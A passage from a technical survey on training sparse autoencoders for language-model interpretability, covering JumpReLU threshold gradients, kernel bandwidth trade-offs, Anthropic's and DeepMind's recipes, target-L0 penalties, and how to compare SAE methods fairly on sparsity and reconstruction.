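Automatic differentiation works on individual inputs, so it would return a zero gradient for every threshold. The true derivative of a jump is an infinitely narrow spike, which no input in a batch will hit exactly. A straight-through estimator keeps the jump in the forward pass but replaces the spike with a rectangle of width ε and height 1/ε in the backward pass.

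Let K(v) be 1 for v between −1/2 and 1/2, and 0 elsewhere. The two substitute derivatives with respect to θ are

- for the activation: −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)
- for the count of active features: −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

The factor θ appears in the first because the activation jumps from 0 to θ, while the count jumps from 0 to 1. With these substitutes, the chain rule gives an average gradient over a batch of N inputs of

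(1/(Nε)) Σ (I_i − λ) K((π_i − θ_i)/ε)

If n inputs lie in the window, within ε/2 of the threshold, the expression equals n/(Nε) times the average of I_i − λ over those inputs. The first factor is the share of inputs in the window divided by the window's width, which estimates the density p_i(θ_i). The second factor estimates E[I_i | π_i = θ_i] − λ. This method is kernel density estimation, and ε is its bandwidth.

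The estimate is accurate only on average. In the example with evenly spread strengths, an input just above the threshold has no error, so I_i = 0 and its term is −λ. An input just below has an error of about θ, so I_i is about 2θ² and its term is about 2θ² − λ. With equal numbers of both, the terms average to the correct value, θ² − λ. At the best threshold, where θ² = λ, the terms are about −λ and +λ, so the gradient is very noisy when a batch has few inputs in the window.

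In practice, the trained parameter is the logarithm of θ, which keeps the threshold positive. The paper's printed pseudocode also departs from the derivation in one line, which passes the feature's activation, instead of its pre-activation, to the step function in the penalty. An input just below the threshold then counts as zero, which is outside the window unless θ is less than ε/2, so only inputs above the threshold contribute to the penalty's gradient. Code that follows this line therefore trains the threshold as if λ were about half its stated value.

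### Bandwidth as a choice between noise and bias

A narrow window contains few inputs, which makes the gradient noisy. A wide window includes inputs far from the threshold, which biases the gradient.

At a density of 1, a window of width ε contains a share ε of all inputs. For a batch of 4,096, the expected number is 4,096ε:

| Bandwidth ε | Inputs in the window | Typical random variation in that number |
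|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.1 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 41 | 16% |

Actual pre-activation densities vary widely. At the start of training on Gemma 2 9B, with inputs scaled to length 1, a random direction's pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 1/60. Their density near zero is then about 24, so a window of width 0.001 there contains about 98 inputs per batch. Suppose instead that a trained feature is present on one input in 1,000, and its pre-activations on those inputs are spread evenly over a range of width 0.1 that includes its threshold. The density at the threshold is then 0.01, so a window of the same width contains an average of one input every 24 batches.

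Such sparse information can be enough because thresholds move slowly. At the learning rate of 0.00007 used by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a threshold typically changes by at most 7% in 1,000 steps. The SAE processes about 4 million inputs in that time, and about 41 of them fall in the window of even the rare feature. The method's developers said in an online discussion that larger batches and gradient averaging, which should both reduce noise, didn't help much.

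The drawback is slow training. For λ = 0.0006, one of the coefficients used for the 2024 Gemma Scope dictionaries, the best threshold for an isolated feature is √0.0006, or about 0.0245. If θ starts at 0.001, its logarithm has to rise by 3.2. This takes about 46,000 steps, or 190 million tokens, if every batch gives a similar gradient. If only one batch in 24 has an input in the window, Adam's scaling makes the average movement about five times slower, and the same rise takes about 0.9 billion tokens. These estimates fit one researcher's report that L0 hardly fell during the first billion tokens with this recipe, whatever the coefficient.

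The evenly spread example also shows the bias. Inputs in the lower half of the window have strengths slightly below θ, so switching them off adds less reconstruction error than switching off an input exactly at the threshold. The average I_i is therefore θ² − θε/4 instead of θ². With λ = 1, the best threshold is 1, but the trained threshold settles at 1.01 for ε = 0.1 and at 1.13 for ε = 1. For a feature whose best threshold is 0.0245, the trained threshold is about 0.5% too high at ε = 0.001, 5% at ε = 0.01 and 18% at ε = 0.033.

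The bias can be larger if many inputs without the concept lie just below the threshold. Suppose these inputs have pre-activations of about 0.01 and the best threshold is 0.0245. A window of 0.001 excludes them, but one of 0.033 extends down to 0.008 and includes them. If activating the feature wouldn't reduce their error, each contributes −λ, as if raising the threshold slightly would turn the feature off, though it is already off. The threshold then rises too far, and the SAE loses activations that were worth keeping.

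Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of bandwidths and found that 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in runs of 2 billion tokens, triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabolic) kernels gave frontiers similar to the rectangular kernel's. The team suspected that the literature on density estimation offers a more principled way to choose the bandwidth ε. Textbook rules make it proportional to the spread of the values, which would give each feature its own bandwidth.

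### The 2024 and 2025 recipes

Anthropic adopted JumpReLU in January 2025 with a much wider window and several other changes.

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical input length | 1 | √n |
| Bandwidth ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Initial threshold | 0.001 | 0.1 or 1.105 |
| Sparsity penalty | Number of active features | tanh of each contribution |
| Substitute gradient trains | Thresholds only | All parameters |
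| Decoder columns | Length 1 | Free length |
| Extra loss on inactive features | None | Small |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |

Most of the 2,000-fold difference between the bandwidths comes from the scale of the inputs. For activations with 3,584 entries, Anthropic's scaling makes vectors about √3584, or 60, times as long. Dividing Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 by this factor gives about 0.033, which is still 33 times as wide as 0.001. With the larger batch as well, about 270 times as many inputs fall in the window at the same density.

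The comparison assumes decoder columns of length 1. The reconstruction depends on each feature's contribution, and in those units the bandwidth is ε‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of the feature's decoder column. Anthropic's columns start at a length of about 0.58, so the converted bandwidth starts at about 0.019 and changes with their length.

At the start of training, Anthropic's window contains practically every input. The encoder weights start as the decoder weights multiplied by n/m, where m is the number of features. With n = 3,584 and m = 131,072, a feature's pre-activations vary by only about 0.016. The recipe sets each encoder bias so that the feature is active on 10,000/m of the inputs, here 7.6%. Almost all pre-activations therefore lie within about 0.1 of the threshold, while the window extends 1 in each direction. Every threshold gets a gradient from practically every input, but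 that gradient barely reflects the density at the threshold. The estimator gives a density of 0.5, when the actual value is about 9. The window contains fewer inputs as the encoder weights grow.

#### The initial threshold

Anthropic's initial threshold is ambiguous. The recipe defines t as the logarithm of the threshold, uses exp(t) in the JumpReLU formula, and initialises t to 0.1. Taken literally, this makes the initial threshold e^0.1, or about 1.105. If 0.1 is meant to be the threshold itself, t should start at about −2.3. On inputs of length 1, the two readings correspond to thresholds of about 0.018 and 0.0017.

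The choice doesn't affect the initial L0, because the encoder biases adjust to the threshold, but it affects the initial reconstruction. About 10,000 features are active on each input, each with an activation slightly above the threshold and a decoder column of length 0.58. If the columns point in random directions, the sum of their contributions has length about 64 at a threshold of 1.105 (the literal reading) and about 6 at 0.1. The inputs have length about 60, so the literal reading roughly doubles the initial squared error. But it keeps the window at positive pre-activations, from about 0.1 to 2.1, while a threshold of 0.1 gives a window from −0.9 to 1.1. Anyone who reproduces the recipe should state which reading they used.

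#### Gradients for the encoder

In the 2024 recipe, the encoder gets a gradient only from inputs on which the feature is active. Anthropic writes that its substitute gradient flows to all model parameters, but the derivative it gives with respect to the pre-activation is the usual one, 1 above the threshold and 0 below. Smoothing the jump would add θ/ε to this derivative inside the window. The encoder could then also learn from inputs just below the threshold, because the extra term would raise the pre-activation on those inputs where activating the feature would reduce the error.

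The 2024 paper says that using substitute gradients for the other parameters as well worked less well than using them only for the thresholds. The different bandwidths might explain the two groups' different conclusions. With θ = 1.105 and ε = 2, the extra term is 0.55, about half the ordinary derivative, and applies to many inputs. With θ = 0.0245 and ε = 0.001, it is 24.5 and applies to very few, which would give the encoder rare, very large updates. Neither group has published a test of this explanation.

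The substitute gradient also changes the strength of Anthropic's tanh penalty. The penalty has no separate derivative for the count, so it affects the threshold only through the derivative of the activation. Inputs in the lower half of the window have zero activation, and the penalty is steepest at zero. For a decoder column of length 1 and θ = 1.105 under the default settings, the estimator acts as if switching a feature off reduced the penalty by about 44, when the actual reduction is 20. At θ = 0.1, the estimator's figure of 7.4 nearly matches the actual 7.6. The nominal λ can therefore understate the pressure on the thresholds.

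#### The loss on inactive features

Anthropic also adds a term it calls the pre-act loss, which it found extremely helpful in reducing dead features:

λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − f_i) ‖d_i‖, with λ_P = 0.000003

For an inactive feature, f_i is zero and the term equals λ_P θ_i ‖d_i‖, so minimizing it as printed lowers the threshold θ_i and shortens the column d_i. Judging by the term's name, the pre-activation was probably meant to appear in place of f_i. If so, the term would also raise the pre-activation of every inactive feature until it reached the threshold.

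The coefficient is very small because the term applies to so many inputs. A feature that is active on one input in 10,000 is inactive on the other 9,999, and the coefficient summed over those inactive inputs comes to 0.03 per activation. Anthropic therefore advises scaling the coefficient in proportion to how often features are active.

### Rescaling a feature changes its bandwidth

An L0 penalty doesn't need the unit-norm constraint, because dividing a feature's encoder weights, bias and threshold by k and multiplying its decoder column by k leaves L0 unchanged.

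*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses this freedom to convert trained JumpReLU SAEs to another activation function. It divides each feature's encoder weights and bias by that feature's threshold and multiplies the decoder column by the same number, so every threshold becomes 1. It then subtracts 1 from each bias, which moves the jump to zero, and the new activation function adds the 1 back for active features.

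A fixed bandwidth, however, is not invariant under this rescaling. Suppose a feature with θ = 0.02 and a decoder column of length 1 is trained with ε = 0.001. The window's width is then 5% of the threshold. Rescaling with k = 10 lowers the threshold to 0.002 but leaves ε at 0.001, so the width becomes 50% of the threshold and the window contains about ten times as many inputs. The SAE computes the same function, but the gradient for the feature's threshold is less noisy and more biased.

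The unit-norm constraint is therefore still useful with an L0 penalty, because it gives the bandwidth ε the same meaning for every feature. Without the constraint, applying the threshold to the contribution f_i‖d_i‖, as one of the software libraries described earlier does, would have the same effect, provided ε is measured in the same units as the contribution.

The difference may not matter much in practice, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped the constraint and the frontier did not change. Neither the squared error nor the L0 penalty favours any particular column length, so lengths that start at 1 have no systematic tendency to move far from it. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about SAEs whose columns start very short or vary widely in length.

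### Building a target L0 into the loss

The same substitute gradients can train the thresholds with a penalty that aims for a chosen L0:

λ (L0/target − 1)²

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with λ = 1. The trained SAEs had L0 values close to their targets, and the frontier was similar to that of the ordinary L0 penalty.

The derivative of the penalty with respect to L0 is 2λ(L0/target − 1)/target, which is roughly how much the penalty rises with one more active feature. This derivative is zero at the target, and extra features usually reduce the error, so L0 tends to settle slightly above the target. For example, with λ = 1 and a target of 50, the derivative reaches 0.0006 at an L0 of 50.75. The automatic controller described in the previous section leaves no such offset because it keeps adjusting λ until L0 reaches the target.

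The result also depends on whether the formula uses the number of active features on each input, as printed, or the average of that number over a batch. If half the inputs have 25 active features and the other half have 75, the average matches a target of 50, so a penalty on the average is zero. A penalty on each input is 0.25λ and pushes all inputs towards the same count. The per-input penalty would therefore reduce one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK, that complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones.

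#### The target under noise

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the target loss in SAEs that add random noise to the pre-activations before applying the threshold, hoping this would lead to more general features. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features and a target L0 of 256 for 10,000 steps on the one-layer model GELU-1L. The noise level below is the initial standard deviation, which the encoder can then change.

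| Noise level | L0 reached | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 269.5 | 92.1% |
| 0.050 | 270.3 | 78.5% |
| 0.135 | 268.1 | 70.7% |
| 0.223 | 331.4 | 63.5% |
| 0.368 | 202.7 | 46.7% |
| 0.607 | 121.7 | 34.0% |

Without noise, L0 ended 5% above the target, the direction expected from the derivative. It stayed at about that level up to a noise level of 0.135, then rose to 29% above the target and fell to less than half the target as the noise increased further. These differences are far larger than the standard deviation across random seeds, which was at most 5.9.

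Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing pre-activations below the threshold faster than the loss can lower it. They don't explain the overshoot at 0.223. The short runs may have contributed, since thresholds can need tens of thousands of steps to move far. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and its noise was deliberately built into the architecture, so it doesn't show that gradient noise from a narrow window would make ordinary JumpReLU SAEs miss their targets.

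Raising the noise level from zero to 0.135 barely changed L0 but lowered the variance explained by the reconstruction from 92% to 71%. Reaching the target L0 therefore does not guarantee a good SAE.

### Bandwidths and schedules in recent work

Google DeepMind kept its 2024 settings for its next large release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of SAEs and related dictionaries trained on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team used a bandwidth of ε = 0.001 in every run, started every SAE threshold at 0.001 and kept the decoder columns at length 1. The inputs again have an average squared length of 1, so the bandwidth means the same as it did in 2024.

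*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bandwidth, ε = 0.001, with λ = 1 and a target L0, to train SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Its batch of 20,480 tokens puts about 20 inputs in the window at a density of 1, five times as many as a batch of 4,096. Other groups that copy this ε should also match the input scale, because the same ε makes a relatively narrower window on longer vectors.

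Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a much wider bandwidth of 1 for the artificial activations in SynthSAEBench, with an initial threshold of 1 as well. The inputs have an average length of 28, so if they are not rescaled, the bandwidth corresponds to about 0.036 on inputs of length 1, close to Anthropic's converted value of 0.033. The decoder columns start at a length of 0.5, which halves the bandwidth when measured in contributions. They tuned some settings to work better on synthetic data but didn't isolate the effect of the bandwidth.

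In all five recipes, ε stays constant throughout training and is the same for every feature. If a threshold rises, the window still becomes narrower relative to it. In the 2024 recipe, the window's width initially equals the threshold but is only 4% of it by the time the threshold reaches 0.0245. A schedule could instead start with a wide window, so that thresholds move quickly, and narrow it later to reduce the bias.

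Feature-specific bandwidths are also still only a suggestion. The 2024 method used one bandwidth, which its developers suspected was too narrow for some features and too wide for others, but they would have needed a reliable way to adapt it during training. One simple rule would be to make ε proportional to each feature's threshold. This is equivalent to rescaling every threshold to 1, as *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* does after training, and then using a single bandwidth.

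#### Changing the target instead

Some researchers vary the sparsity target during training. McDougall and colleagues build their multi-layer dictionaries from features of trained single-layer SAEs. Together, these features produce a higher L0 than the researchers want, so they start with a high target and lower it to its final value over 50,000 steps.

An experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* supports starting with L0 above the target and lowering it. It used synthetic inputs with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. BatchTopK SAEs started at an L0 of either 20 or 2, moved linearly to 11 over 25,000 steps and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAEs that started at 20 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 still had many incorrect features at the end, probably because training can't easily undo the mixing of correlated features that a low L0 encourages.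 JumpReLU SAEs might behave differently, since their thresholds also have to adjust.

The penalty in *Gemma Scope 2* is a variant of the target loss:

λ (2/target) (L0 − target)²

McDougall and colleagues say they scaled the penalty so that its gradient roughly matches that of an ordinary L0 penalty with the same λ when L0 is twice the target, but the printed formula has a slope of 4λ at that point. A factor of 1/(2 × target) would give the slope they describe. Anyone reusing their λ would need to check which version the code contains.

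McDougall and colleagues also add a frequency penalty, similar to the one Smith and colleagues used. A feature's frequency is the average of its on-or-off value over a batch, so the straight-through estimator can provide a gradient for this penalty too. In the 2024 experiments on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs had more features active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, although these were fewer than 80 of about 131,000 features (less than 0.06%). With a strong frequency penalty, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate such features entirely.

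## How these choices move the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction

A larger λ moves an SAE along its frontier between sparsity and reconstruction, so comparing one run of each method can't show whether a new method has shifted the frontier unless the two runs have the same L0.

Anthropic's one-layer runs from April 2024 can serve as a baseline. Their normalised squared error is 0.131 at an L0 of 20 and 0.066 at an L0 of 39. Suppose a new method scores 0.07 at an L0 of 30. Its error is 47% lower than the sparser run's, but much of that reduction comes from using ten more active features. Interpolating between the two baseline runs gives an error of 0.086 to 0.097 at an L0 of 30, depending on the assumed shape of the curve, so the improvement at equal sparsity is 19% to 28%. The methods can also be compared at equal error. The baseline needs an L0 of about 37 to reach 0.07, so the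 new method uses about a fifth fewer active features. Where the curve of error against L0 is nearly flat, a small difference in error can correspond to a very large saving in features.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Many other scores depend strongly on L0, so a method can seem to improve them when it has only changed the sparsity.

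### What a fair comparison holds equal

Wider dictionaries usually reach a lower loss, so the SAEs being compared should have the same number of features. They should also be trained on the same number of tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), L0 tends to rise with the number of training tokens when the other settings stay the same, so a longer run can end up at a different point on the frontier even with the same λ.

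Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of steps. If one method needs more compute per step, researchers have to choose whether to compare methods at equal tokens or equal compute. Input scale also matters because it changes the effect of λ and the bandwidth. Researchers should score the SAEs on the same tokens, with the same rule for special tokens such as the start-of-text token.

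L0 is unreliable even at equal compute. In the earlier cases where Anthropic saw L0 fall by 30% at equal compute, L1 and the squared error each changed by less than 1%.

Very weak activations could explain this. Suppose 70 features each contribute a vector of length 1 and another 30 each contribute one of length 0.02, all perpendicular and all correct. Turning off the weak features cuts L0 by 30% but L1 by only 0.85%, and adds 0.012 to the squared error.

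This would look like a large advance on a frontier plot. In Anthropic's runs on the MLP of a four-layer model, raising λ enough to cut L0 by 30% would increase the error by roughly 15% to 18%. Reporting L1 next to L0, or counting only activations above a small cut-off, would help reveal such cases.

### The 2024 comparison on Gemma 2 9B

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Every SAE had about 131,000 features and trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off. The main measure was delta loss.

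JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed better than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues plot these gaps without giving numbers, and call JumpReLU a "mild improvement". Gated SAEs need up to 50% more compute per step, so training with equal compute instead of equal tokens would probably have widened JumpReLU's lead over them.

A Gated SAE with shared encoder directions can compute the same functions as a JumpReLU SAE, so the performance gap between them must come from training. JumpReLU's developers later said in an online discussion that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 in JumpReLU SAEs gave a worse frontier between sparsity and reconstruction, not significantly better than that of Gated SAEs. This suggests much of the gain comes from penalising the number of active features directly.

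The drawback of both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs was that some features were active on over 10% of tokens. Each SAE had fewer than 80 of these features, but they make up a larger share of the features active on an average token than of the dictionary. If an SAE with an L0 of 100 has 75 such features, they account for at least 7.5 of the 100 active features on an average token. With a cut-off of 1% of tokens instead of 10%, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent features as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0.

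Five people rated 405 features from 81 SAEs and found features from the three methods similarly interpretable. The very frequent features tended to be harder to interpret, but this had little effect on the average.

Very frequent features explain at most part of JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that removing these features might push JumpReLU's frontier back towards that of Gated SAEs, but the SAEs that Smith and colleagues trained with a frequency penalty still compared well with Gated SAEs.

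Smith and colleagues also questioned how much the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction matters. They tested whether SAE features could detect harmful requests. A linear classifier on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A classifier using about 20 SAE features worked on familiar prompts but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. They advised researchers to focus much less on improving the trade-off and more on understanding why SAEs fall short on such tasks.

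### Testing SAEs on known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers usually rely on indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets out minimum requirements for these scores. For example, a score should rise during training and barely change when the same SAE is scored again with a different random seed.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid the problem in SynthSAEBench by generating artificial activations from known features. The standard dataset has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly. On average, 34 features are active at once, and a few are far more common than the rest. About two thirds of the features form trees, where a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Features with the same parent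 are never active together.

The SAEs have only 4,096 features, fewer than the number of concepts in the data, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per setting. Four of these, L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, has no separate encoder. It picks the decoder column that best matches the input, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats this on what remains until it has made k selections.

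Reconstruction was measured by variance explained, and recovery of the true features by two metrics. The first is the average cosine similarity between decoder columns and true directions after the best one-to-one matching. The second is the F1 score of each SAE feature as a detector of its closest true feature, averaged over SAE features.

The SAEs ranked very differently on reconstruction than on recovery of the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but did best on both recovery measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell in between and were close to each other on all three measures. In a variant with deeper trees, L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary widely, they found that L1 SAEs matched the true directions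 better than any other kind, which they could not explain.

Linear classifiers trained on labelled examples reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to improve on 0.88. Changing L0 doesn't close the gap, because a higher L0 gives SAE features fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Good reconstruction can be a misleading sign of how well an SAE recovers features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the directions overlapped more and feature recovery got worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs still explained more variance, apparently by using chance overlaps between directions to reduce the remaining error.

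Matryoshka SAEs show a similar pattern on a real model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that they cut a measure of feature absorption on Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 at matched sparsity. They also explained two percentage points less variance, so they would look worse on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity.

SynthSAEBench favours SAEs because every true feature in it is a fixed direction, which matches the assumption behind SAEs. A method that fails on this benchmark is unlikely to do well on a language model, but one that succeeds might still do poorly on a language model.

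### Good reconstruction at too low an L0

A frontier can also be misleading for a single kind of SAE, because the mixing at low L0 mentioned earlier lowers the reconstruction error.

Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Their directions are perpendicular, both have strength 1, and the SAE can use only one feature per input. With the correct column for feature 1, the SAE reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second, so the average squared error is 0.4. *Sparse but Wrong*, by the same two researchers, shows that tilting this column towards feature 2, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, lowers the average error to 0.154. The SAE could reach zero error with one column for feature 1 and another for the sum of both features, but then it would have no column for feature 2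 alone.

One experiment used five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. A second SAE started from the correct solution but moved away from it when trained at an L0 of 1.8. Its decoder columns for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, the added component was negative too. Steering a model with such a column would change several concepts at once.

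A larger dataset had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many features correctly, but at an L0 of 5 every column was affected. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so the wrong dictionary would look better on a frontier plot.

The paper also proves that mixing lowers the error whenever some inputs have more active features than a TopK SAE can use, even if the features are uncorrelated. In the five-feature experiment, however, the SAE did not mix features when they were uncorrelated. This may be because the proof assumes an SAE without biases, whereas a decoder bias can supply the average contribution of features that the SAE leaves out.

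### Using decoder overlap to find the right L0

If many columns contain part of the same common feature, they become more similar to one another. The researchers therefore propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i < j

For example, if the true directions are perpendicular and two columns each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0. In the 50-feature dataset, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs with only 25 features, it was lowest at about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 therefore depends on dictionary size.

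In BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on 500 million tokens, with three seeds per L0. Small sets of their features, tested as classifiers on more than 100 tasks, also did best at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that they may be too sparse. An L0 of 200 is also the top of the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparisons.

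This evidence is weaker than the evidence from synthetic data, because the true L0 of a language model is unknown and the two indirect measures could agree for some other reason. On Gemma, c_dec stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, so it is better for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the exact optimum. The experiments also covered only a few layers of small models.

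One L0 may not suit every feature. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most columns seemed less mixed at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but some seemed more mixed. The SAE may have been too sparse for some features and too dense for others.

Adjusting L0 automatically during training by following the slope of c_dec worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The value of c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0, and the adjustment can easily overshoot to an L0 that is too low, from which an SAE may not recover.

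### When L0 stays near the true value

Training an SAE with the JumpReLU recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 may produce the right L0 without careful tuning of λ. On the 50-feature dataset, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ.

Suppose each feature is either absent or has a strength between 4 and 6, and all feature directions are perpendicular. Leaving out a feature that is present adds at least 4² = 16 to the squared error. If the penalty is about λ per active feature, keeping every feature that is present lowers the loss whenever λ is below 16. Any λ below 16 that is high enough to remove false activations therefore gives the correct L0.

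Real features may not have such a clear gap between present and absent. If their strengths range continuously down to zero, the best threshold for an isolated feature is √λ, so any change in λ also changes L0. The effect may also not be specific to Anthropic's recipe, since a forum post about these experiments reports that ordinary L1 SAEs settle near the true L0 even more consistently on synthetic data.

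Nobody appears to have shown the same plateau on a language model. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained JumpReLU SAEs with L0 values both far below and far above 250, so changing λ can still move L0 a long way. At high L0, these SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the classification tasks. The researchers suspect this is because JumpReLU can keep each feature's threshold near its right value, whereas a trained BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all features. The JumpReLU thresholds varied more between features as L0 rose, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

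The runs also departed from Anthropic's schedule by raising λ over only the first 100 million of 1 billion tokens and keeping the learning rate constant, so they don't test the full-length ramp.

### Which changes account for the gains

Few comparisons isolate a norm rule or a schedule. The table lists the evidence for the main changes.

| Change | Effect on the frontier | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
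| Removing the unit-norm constraint from JumpReLU SAEs | None | Nothing reported |
| Norm-weighted L1 instead of unit-norm columns in Gated SAEs | Little or none | Initial column length, decoder gradients, resampling |
| L1 instead of L0 penalty in JumpReLU SAEs | Worse | Nothing reported |
| Anthropic's April 2024 recipe | Lower loss, no separate frontier | Norm rule, initialisation, input scaling, λ warmup |
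| Anthropic's January 2025 recipe | None published | Activation function, penalty, gradients, initialisation, λ warmup, loss on inactive features |
| Longer or shorter λ warmup alone | No published test | Not applicable |

The choice between the two norm rules doesn't seem to affect the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction for SAEs with thresholds or gates. For ordinary L1 SAEs, Anthropic's results don't separate the effect of the norm rule from the effects of the other changes.

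The clearest gains come from separating the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of how strongly it contributes. Gated SAEs do this, and correcting shrinkage in ordinary SAEs after training recovered only a small part of Gated SAEs' advantage. JumpReLU SAEs then improved on Gated SAEs with a different training objective.

The best-controlled evidence on schedules is about feature recovery. The previous section's experiment with changing L0 targets supports approaching the final L0 from above, as a gradual rise in λ usually does, but it doesn't show how long the rise should last.

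Gains from separate papers may not combine. Gated SAEs need roughly half as many active features as an L1 baseline, and so do SAEs trained to preserve the language model's output instead of its activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that no study has compared the two methods under matched conditions or tested them together, so we have no basis for expecting a combined method to need only a quarter as many.
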